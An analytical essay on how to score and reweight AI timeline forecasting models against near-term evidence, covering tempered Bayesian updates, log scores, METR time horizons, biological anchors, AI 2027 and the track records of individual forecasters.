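Suppose model A predicts fourfold annual growth and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, which puts TAI 10 years away. Model B predicts tenfold annual growth and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, which puts TAI 12 years away. If growth is actually tenfold and the gap is actually 10 orders of magnitude, TAI is 10 years away. Model A gets the date right because it underestimates both growth and the gap, and the two errors cancel out.

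Scoring the two models on growth favors B. Suppose each model's forecast of the year's growth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, and B's forecast gave that result about seven times the probability density that A's did. If the models started with equal weights, B's weight rises to 0.88 after that year and to 0.98 after a second year like it. The weighted average of the two dates has then moved from 11 years after the start to almost 12, away from the true figure of 10.

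The arithmetic is correct, and the models disagreed about a prediction that was clear, fixed in advance and relevant to the date. The update is wrong because it weights each model as a whole, so B's requirement gains weight because B's growth rate was accurate.

The obvious repair is to score the parts separately. Growth data should correct the growth rate in both models and leave the weights on their requirements alone. With tenfold growth, A's date becomes 6 years and B's 12, for an average of 9. That happens to be closer to the truth than 12, but it needn't have been. The better reason for the repair is that it keeps the disagreement about the requirement, which two years of growth data did nothing to settle. (Good growth forecasts might still be a sign of a generally good forecaster, which is a separate argument about whether accuracy carries over.)

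A model's growth rate and compute requirement can't be treated separately if its builder used the growth rate to estimate the requirement. Suppose that time horizons double every five months and that an Automated Coder is twelve doublings away, so the wait is five years. A builder who thinks effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year will put the requirement 5 orders of magnitude away. A builder who thinks it grows by half an order of magnitude a year will put the requirement 2.5 away and get the same date. Correcting the second builder's growth rate to one order of magnitude a year, without also changing the requirement, would wrongly cut the wait to two and a half years.

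The AI Futures Project fixed a mismatch of this kind in August 2026. Its earlier model linked capabilities to effective compute as if AI were not yet speeding up research, but included the speed-up in its projections. As AI's contribution grew, this would have made the model's forecast for the Automated Coder too early.

### What could test the requirement?

Nobody can measure the requirement yet, but models can make different predictions about what AI will be able to do before reaching it. The automation of AI research is probably the most useful example. Suppose the builders of the two models with tenfold annual growth and gaps of 6 and 12 orders of magnitude both think that AI will manage 20% of research tasks once effective compute is within four orders of magnitude of the requirement. The first model then reaches 20% in two years and the second in eight. Allowing for uncertainty, the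 first might give an 80% chance of 20% automation within three years, and the second 10%. Reaching 20% in that time would favour the lower requirement by 8 to 1, while failing to reach it would favour the higher one by 4.5 to 1.

This test depends on the second builder's assumption that going from 20% to full automation takes four orders of magnitude. If the builder had assumed ten, that model would also reach 20% in two years, and the observation wouldn't distinguish the two models. Davidson's takeoff model includes an estimate of this distance. A model without one can't be tested this way, and a builder who is free to change the estimate afterwards can reconcile almost any amount of automation with almost any requirement for full automation.

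Time horizons have the same weakness, and the AI Futures Project thinks it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A horizon that keeps doubling on schedule is good evidence for the trend but much weaker evidence about how far the trend must go to reach an Automated Coder. Time horizons also add little to ordinary benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, so giving a model full credit for predicting both benchmark scores and time horizons would count much of the same evidence twice.

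Coding uplift has a more direct link to the requirement in the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model. The model contains an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. Its builders use today's uplift and its growth rate to estimate the level at which AI could do all the coding. A new measurement of uplift therefore changes the requirement itself, but only through the assumed shape of the curve. If a few very hard tasks remain beyond AI long after it can do the rest, the requirement could be much higher with the same uplift today. The requirement is also for an Automated Coder, so it doesn't include the further progress needed to reach TAI.

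A sudden acceleration could help to test models in which AI speeds up its own development. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it did so within two to three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. If, for illustration, it detects 90% of real accelerations, an alarm favours acceleration by only 2.4 to 1, and the absence of an alarm counts against it by about 6 to 1. In the real data, the pace rose 1.95-fold from April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique may explain the rise without any feedback loop.

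### Why fitting the past earns less credit

Builders often support a model by showing that it reproduces past trends. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the difference matters. John Maynard Keynes thought it didn't. In his view, a hypothesis that someone proposes before seeing the data usually has other grounds in its favour, and the extra support comes from those grounds.

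Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it reproduces their noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out their example. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, Penny's success earns it nothing extra. If they arrive at different ones, we may be able to compare the theories directly with the Akaike information criterion, which in this form is

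$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Each additional parameter has to multiply the likelihood by at least 2.7 to be worth including. Penny's success matters when we can't make this comparison, because we don't know the theories or how she and Annie built them. It is then evidence that she didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it lacks a guard against overfitting.

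Comparing timeline models by their fit to past data and number of fitted parameters, $k$, often doesn't help. For example, titotal's two time-horizon curves had the same number of parameters and fitted almost equally well, so the criterion hardly distinguishes them, although their forecasts for 2030 were very different. For larger models, $k$ is unclear because people set many of the parameters by judgment, with the past data in mind, and nobody knows how many of those to count as fitted. New data would be more informative in both cases.

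Past data used to build a model can still support parts of it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing a class's average test score from the students' scores. The result fits the data by construction, yet it is about as well supported as a claim can be. John Worrall, another philosopher in this debate, adds that data used to set a theory's free parameter support the finished theory only if there is independent support for its core. So if a builder calculates the past growth of training compute and puts it into a model, the data strongly support the growth rate, but not the claim that some particular amount of compute is enough for TAI.

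### The logarithmic score

To compare forecasts fairly, we need a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, so it is zero for a certain and correct forecast and negative for anything else. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

If an event has true chance $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the slope of the expected logarithmic score with respect to $p$ is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by stating the true chance. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

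Suppose model A gives an event a 90% chance and model B gives it 60%, and each model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, A scores −0.11 and B scores −0.51. If it doesn't, A scores −2.30 and B scores −0.92. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the first outcome favours A by 1.5 to 1 and the second favours B by 4 to 1. For A, three hits wouldn't make up for one miss. A model that gave a 100% chance to something that didn't happen would score minus infinity.

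For quantities such as training compute, the score uses the probability density at the observed value. Changing the units changes every model's score by the same amount, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Adding up each model's scores and converting the differences between the totals back into ratios gives exactly the Bayesian update, provided each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account.

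### Discounting the evidence

The ordinary update takes these ratios at face value. That is too much for timeline models, which are all wrong in some respects and whose near-term predictions bear only loosely on the date. A discounted update raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \, L_i^{\eta}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the likelihood of model $i$. A power of 1 gives Bayes' theorem and a power of 0 ignores the data. The table shows the effect of evidence that favours one of two models by 20 to 1. The models start with equal weights, and the favoured one gives a 60% chance of TAI by some year, while the other gives 20%.

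| Power | Evidence counts as | Weight on the favoured model | Combined chance of TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.71 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 | 53% |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 58% |

Statisticians developed such updates for models that are only approximately right. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the data are a slightly corrupted version of what the model describes. If so, we should ask only that the model's data be close to the observed data, and they show that this is roughly equivalent to using the power

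$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $\alpha$ reflects how much corruption to tolerate. The data count as $n\eta$ observations, which is never more than $\alpha$. In the paper's example, someone testing whether a coin is fair wants to ignore biases of about two percentage points, so they set $\alpha$ to 1,250. If the coin comes up heads 51% of the time, the ordinary update eventually leads them to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, while the discounted update still favours it. If it comes up heads 56% of the time, both updates lead them to reject the hypothesis.

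The same idea helps with the earlier example, in which one model always gives "yes" a probability of 60%, another always gives it 90%, and the answer is "yes" 75% of the time. Bayesian model averaging gave the first model a weight of 0.99 after 100 questions. With $\alpha$ at 20, that weight is 0.67, and it never goes above 0.70 no matter how many questions there are. A constant power of 0.3 would only delay the problem, because 1,000 questions would still count as 300.

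### Who chooses the power?

Most proposals set the power from the data. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, choose it so that the information expected from one observation matches what it would be if the model were true. When the data vary more than the model allows, the power falls below 1. They warn that too high a power leaves too little uncertainty and too low a power leaves too much. SafeBayes picks the power with the smallest cumulative logarithmic loss as the data come in. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested these two methods and two others, and found that the methods have different aims. All four did well in some examples, but in others the model was too wrong for any of them to correct.

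Some rules for choosing the power can also fail without an obvious warning. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, studied a rule that chooses the smallest power at which the data still look typical of the fitted model. He proved that for a standard linear model with the usual uninformative prior, the chosen power doesn't depend on the data. In his simulations, the rule's 90% intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a power chosen on held-out data. Lai et al. (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, report that coarsening also has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations.

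*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends choosing the power by "external" criteria, such as prediction errors on test data. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) does this for a set of rival models, choosing the power that minimizes the squared error of the models' probabilities on a validation set. Timeline forecasters have no arrival dates to validate against, and a power tuned on near-term questions would have the same limitation as stacking weights fitted to those questions.

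Choosing the power therefore takes judgment, but a forecaster can give reasons for the choice. For instance, if forty quarterly scores contain about as much information as twelve independent ones, that is a reason to use a power of 0.3. The forecaster can also choose the power before seeing the scores and publish the combined forecast for several powers, as in the table above.

The power to which a likelihood is raised can differ between kinds of evidence, with a lower power for chip prices than for research automation, but it has to be the same for every model. Suppose a model gave a 5% probability to something that happened. Its likelihood is 0.05 at a power of 1 and 0.41 at a power of 0.3, so using the lower power for that model alone would unfairly reduce its penalty for the mistake.

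Discounting also doesn't remove the need to separate growth from the requirement. In the example where model B had the better score but the worse date, two years of growth data favoured B by about 52 to 1. Raising that ratio to the power of 0.3 reduces it to 3.3 to 1, but the average date still moves in the wrong direction, from 11 years to 11.5.

### An audit of the available evidence

Even a well-designed scoring scheme needs data that link compute to capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public records and became an audit of those records. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, with a cutoff of August 12, 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR.

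The missing data differ between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems by hand and used only public sources, so the proportions don't describe the whole field, and AI companies presumably know their own figures. But an outsider using this record would have only seven data points for scoring a model's claim about how horizons rise with compute, none of them from 2026. Scoring the same model's forecast of horizons by date would be much easier, but it would test growth and the requirement only in combination.

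METR's time-horizon work also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, and Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 results will be too high, and a model that predicted fast progress will score well on every one. This is a good reason to give time-horizon data a low power.

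Changes to benchmarks make it harder to keep a prediction fixed. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measure, and each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecast of five doublings on the old version therefore becomes about six on the new one, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 7.0. If horizons double every five months, that interval is more than nine months wide, which could hide a modest disagreement between two models. Under Costa's assumptions, reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. He recommends that forecasters name the exact benchmark version and the method for converting to its successor, and commit in advance to a test that uses proper scoring rules and still works after the benchmark changes.

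## What has the near-term record shown since 2020?

Enough predictions made for the years since 2020 can now be checked to compare several timeline models, and many individual forecasters, with what happened. Most predicted slower AI progress than occurred. But nearly all of this evidence concerns growth rather than the compute requirement.

### Biological anchors and the takeoff model

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the growth forecasts in Cotra's 2020 model and Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's later estimates from 2020 to 2025 data. He drew on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. Both models were close on spending and chip prices, so they roughly predicted the boom in data centres. Neither accounted for companies training each system for longer. Their large error was on algorithms, which they forecast would become about 30% more efficient each year.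 Epoch AI estimates that efficiency rose 200%, or tripled, each year.

Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of the forecast least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving about every 16 months, or a gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system nobody has built. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Her forecast would have been too low even without the adjustment, which lowered it further.

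An error like this grows with the length of the forecast. The difference between 1.3-fold and threefold is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or about 11 orders of magnitude over thirty years. That is nearly as large as the gap between the medians of Cotra's lowest and highest anchors, which is 13 orders of magnitude.

Alexander and Crox disagree about the total error. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, says the two models predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox's update puts predicted growth at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at about 12-fold, so they differ mainly on the prediction. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical compute, before algorithmic gains, so he may have mistakenly used that figure for the prediction. A rough check supports 2.5. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve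 orders of magnitude, and steady growth from 2020 would cover that distance as follows.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

Only the first row comes near Cotra's median in the early 2050s. Alexander also thinks correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to today's. That correction raises growth from 2.5-fold to 5.8-fold and gives a date of about 2036. The other errors, including the missing growth in training time, all pushed the date later too.

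With corrected inputs, Davidson's model puts full automation of the economy at about 2030 instead of 2040. But the new growth rates alone move it only to late 2034. The update also assumes that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two changes together give late 2028, and the 2030 figure is the average of an aggressive, a central and a conservative scenario. Much of the ten-year shift therefore depends on a judgment about automation rather than on Epoch AI's measurements.

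The original growth rates therefore deserve almost no weight today. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the brain is a good guide to the requirement.

### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario included dated predictions about benchmarks, computation, revenue and research speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantity a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that the quantity is changing as fast as it does in the scenario. A benchmark score that took twelve months to rise as far as it rose in nine months of the scenario would have a pace of 0.75.

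They put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computation and would otherwise dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%, so the choice of average matters about as much as anything that changed between the first grading and the second. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

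The August figure comes from a different set of predictions. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and began grading research speed-up inside companies separately from the speed-up available to the public. So the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean AI progress caught up with the scenario.

In AI 2027, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027. At 70% it would begin in October 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computation and research staff to slow, so in February they moved the start to mid-2028.

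The scenario's authors also grade it. They publish their estimates in a spreadsheet and report misses. For example, China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and the leading American companies' security is weaker than predicted. Their worst score was for public concern about AI, as measured by a survey, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. But if they reconsider a measure only when the result goes against them, their grades will be too high.

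An outside check found an error in the other direction, with the scenario's revenue forecast too low. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that month at about $65 billion.

AI 2027 describes a single course of events and attaches no probabilities to its steps, so one cannot compute a likelihood from it. Todd notes that it represented what its authors thought most likely, and that their median forecast was later. The grades support models in which capabilities grow fast, but so far provide little evidence about the takeoff itself, which the scenario places in 2027.

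### S-curves and exponentials

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's time horizons might already be levelling off. They took the 15 systems that METR classed as state of the art and fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential at first. Its turning point comes at half the ceiling, and growth slows from there. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

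The comparison favours the S-curve unfairly. METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, which keeps the proportional errors small, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves and scored both curves against those values. They acknowledge that the two errors are therefore not directly comparable. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and they scored it on the same data they used to fit it.

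METR's later measurements are a better test. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted turning point, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By then the curve was past half its ceiling, so if it fits GPT-5 well, the ceiling can be no more than about 4.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR had added the Opus 4.5 measurement to its public data seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data set stops with a system from November 2025.

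Starting from GPT-5, several curves can be compared with the February measurement six months later.

| Curve | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fitted S-curve | at most about 4.6 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 4.1 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 7.5 hours |
| Measured, with 95% interval | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The S-curve falls below the whole interval, but so does METR's original exponential. The 135-day figure is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives about 3.5 months for systems from 2024 and 2025, after METR's January 2026 update. So the measurements favour an exponential over the fitted S-curve, but a faster one than METR first published.

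They don't rule out S-curves in general. One with a later turning point and a higher ceiling would also fit the new data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the ceiling would be hard to estimate because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either kind of curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

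Their paper also has a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by one for reasoning. It puts the turning points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Each curve can at most double after its turning point, so the horizon in this model grows less than fourfold after June 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass that limit in early 2027.

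By May 2026 METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had too few long tasks. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Most of that range is above 16 hours, where the original tasks can't distinguish one system from another. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

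METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Systems remain weaker where success takes judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. If a timeline model extrapolates from coding horizons to the automation of all AI research, this evidence supports continued growth in coding horizons but not the extension to all AI research.

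One of two reanalyses of the measurements, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty therefore has little effect on forecasts of the trend, but it matters more for a model that needs to know when the horizon reaches a particular length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 2025 rate.

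*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in the time a task takes humans adds equally to its difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time across both ranges would mean that ability was improving faster in the second. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

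### How individual forecasters did

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress over 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited people mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
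| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in the year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, far short of the result.

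These results do little to show whether early or late timeline models are more accurate. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when AGI will arrive, as Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil have done.

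Forecasts that ran into 2026 did worse. Todd scored forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts were faster than most, but still too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected systems to reach a three-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and systems reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to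 one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Timeline models have the same problem when a forecaster averages two growth rates. If one of the rates turns out to be right, every forecast based on the average is wrong.

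All these misses therefore share a cause, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence. They still count against models that assumed growth would stay at its pre-2024 rate. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own. AI's economic effects haven't come faster than expected, since he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

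### Is progress speeding itself up?

A growth rate that keeps rising would be evidence for the feedback loop in the takeoff model and the AI Futures Model, but a single step up to a new steady rate could have another cause.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure comes from a benchmark that allows systems only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks companies have trained them on most heavily.

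In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best systems separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speed-up for the industry as a whole. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale training on reasoning tasks later than OpenAI did. If so, the 2025 speed-up gives little support to the feedback loop. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic does support it, and the company's rate of improvement over the next year could help decide between the two explanations.

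The same question arises with pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

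In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation than AI-driven research, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep fall in loss should end once those improvements are used up, whereas a feedback loop should keep the loss falling fast. The steeper line also covers less than a year.

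Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which systems learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss could therefore become a good test of forecasts about pretraining, but a weak one of forecasts about automation. None of the timeline models has a published forecast for loss, so for now the acceleration can't change their relative weights by any formal rule.

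### Correct the input or cut the weight?

If a model got one input badly wrong, a forecaster can either lower the model's weight or rerun it with the correct input and keep the weight unchanged.

Astral Codex Ten partly defends the biological anchors model. Since 2020, AI has improved mainly through more computation, and effective compute has been a useful measure of that improvement. The anchors themselves, which critics attacked most, turned out to matter little, because keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast. Correcting just two parameters, growth in computation and algorithmic progress, would have produced a forecast in 2020 that still looked good six years later.

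Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI well before the 2050s if the existing one proved that slow. Researchers have not replaced that approach, but he was right that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra's date.

Critics of the defence also doubt that the anchors' errors cancel out. Averaging removes errors if the estimates scatter around the truth, but they see no evidence that the evolution anchor, which counts computation done almost entirely in the nervous systems of tiny worms, is too high by about as much as the lifetime anchor is too low. Alexander accepts that a sensible average may have been luck. The critics also object that Cotra's calculation counts only the computation used in training, although reasoning models improve partly by doing more computation when they answer.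 Alexander replies that this gain is probably too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

The defence also relies on hindsight. Analysts knew which input to correct because it had failed. Readers of Cotra's report in 2020 had only the published inputs, which implied less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's median forecast. Cotra had fixed the main growth rates at single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and Alexander thinks that using distributions might have exposed how much depended on algorithmic progress.

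These criticisms are fair, but lowering a model's weight is a poor response when we know the direction of its error. The table applies each treatment to Epoch AI's five models. For illustration, it assumes that the biological anchors model gives an 80% chance of TAI by 2050 once its inputs are corrected.

| Treatment of biological anchors | Its weight after rescaling | Combined chance of TAI by 2050 |
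|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 29% |
| Weight halved, inputs unchanged | 0.33 | 23% |
| Inputs corrected, weight unchanged | 0.50 | 45% |
| Inputs corrected, weight halved | 0.33 | 34% |

Only halving the weight on biological anchors makes the combined forecast later, even though the evidence was that AI had progressed faster than the model assumed. Biological anchors gave the highest probability of TAI by 2050, so the lost weight goes to models that expect TAI later. Correcting the model's input moves the forecast earlier.

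### Separate weights for the structure and the numbers

The two treatments answer different questions, so a forecaster can keep two kinds of weight. One is for a model's structure, such as the claim that TAI arrives when effective compute reaches some requirement. The other is for each set of numbers that someone might put into that structure:

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_s w_s \sum_v q_{v \mid s}\, P_{s,v}(T \le t).$$

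Here $w_s$ is the weight on structure $s$, and $q_{v \mid s}$ is the share of that weight given to version $v$ of its numbers. The shares within each structure sum to one. If the 2020 version of biological anchors keeps 5% of the structure's weight and the corrected version gets the rest, the combined chance for 2050 is 44.5%. The structure still has half the total weight, though little of it goes to the 2020 numbers.

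Growth data should change $q$, because the structure works equally well with any growth rate. They should change $w$ only if the structure itself implied something about growth. Biological anchors implied that AI ability would keep rising with effective compute, without a wholly new approach, and its record on this is fairly good.

When a model structure's main prediction fails, the scores of all its old versions should count against the structure. The turning point of an S-curve is such a prediction, because an early turning point is most of what distinguishes an S-curve from an exponential. Suppose someone refits the curve every year and each time predicts that growth is about to slow. If each refitted curve gives a 20% chance to the growth that follows, and an exponential gives 60%, then after three years the evidence favours the exponential by 27 to 1. A forecaster who treated each refit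 as a harmless correction would still give the two equal weights.

Correcting one input can also require changes to the rest of a model. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it passed 10²⁹ in 2026, which is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. TAI hasn't arrived, so this growth is evidence against that anchor, and leaving its weight at 5% after correcting the growth rate would make the new date slightly too early. A large error in an input that the builder called uncertain is also a reason to widen the ranges on other inputs based on similar guesses.

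A corrected model also has to be judged on its own predictions. Alexander notes that the new date of 2030 matches what people now expect, but their agreement adds little evidence because they have seen the same data on computation and algorithms. The corrected model's record can start with predictions made after 2025.

The 2025 update replaced a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with one based on how much research AI could already automate, which is a bigger change than revising a growth rate. Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors a weight of 0.50 when its requirement was estimated from the brain. They were judging that method, so the weight shouldn't automatically apply to a model that estimates the requirement from automation.

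## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to the arrival date?

Reweighting models by their near-term accuracy makes sense only if models that are more accurate on near-term questions also tend to be more accurate about the arrival date. Nobody can test this directly until TAI arrives. The closest evidence comes from human forecasters, including some whose 25-year forecasts can now be checked.

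### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

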